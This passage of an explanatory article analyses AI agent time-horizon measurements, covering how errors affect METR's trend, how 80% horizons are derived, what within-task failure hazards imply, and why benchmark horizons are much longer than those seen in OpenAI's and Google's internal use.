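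The trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers, the human times for those tasks would be too short compared with the others, and horizons would really be growing faster than METR's chart shows.

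### From one horizon to the next level of reliability

A 50% chance of success is too low for many uses, so forecasters also want to know how long a task can be before success falls below 80%. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) calculates this 80% horizon for curves like METR's by multiplying the 50% horizon by 4^(−1/β). A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of three hours if β = 1, or about 1.2 hours if β = 0.6. Zhao also cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which allowing tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

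Zhao shows that the curve can't support conclusions about how a model's risk of failure changes during a single task. Some analysts have inferred from its shape that the risk per minute falls as the task goes on, but the average risk can fall even when the risk on each task is constant. Suppose that half the tasks carry a failure risk of 10% a minute and half carry 1%. After an hour, almost all the surviving attempts are on the easier tasks, so the average risk has fallen from 5.5% to about 1%, although it never changed on any single task.

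If the risk of failure per minute is constant, passing the same task four times in a row is as hard as passing one task four times as long, so the horizon for four straight successes should be four times shorter than the usual one. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which that horizon was only about 2.4 times shorter. This would suggest that the risk rises during a task, if the early part of a long task is as easy as a short task.

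That condition did not hold in Zhao's experiments. Two open reasoning models were less accurate on the same opening steps when the prompt asked for twice as many steps in total. Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. The tasks were artificial, but the results are a reason to doubt calculations that treat a long project as a string of short tasks with known success rates. The trend in 50% horizons across models doesn't depend on such calculations.

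### Horizons on real work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark time horizons with data OpenAI and Google have published on their internal AI use. Naam uses horizons at 80% success and estimates the benchmark horizons from ECI scores. For the same models, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

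The gap is even larger when the comparison uses the best models available on 1 September 2026. Their estimated benchmark horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

Part of the difference probably comes from how clearly each task defines success. Benchmark tasks need instructions and automated tests, while real work often has neither. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports a similar gap in programming, where maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests.

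The comparison also has weaknesses. The benchmark horizons are converted from another index rather than measured, and an 80% horizon is very sensitive to impossible tasks, which Naam lists among critics' objections. If 15% of real tasks are impossible, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With β = 0.6, that requirement alone makes the 80% horizon ten times shorter. If more than 20% are impossible, no model can have an 80% horizon, so faulty tasks impose a ceiling just as they do on an ordinary benchmark.

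Time horizons on benchmarks and on real work could double at the same rate, so a constant gap between them would not mean that progress was levelling off. Naam's more relevant finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Four months of data from one company is not enough to distinguish a slower exponential from the start of a plateau.
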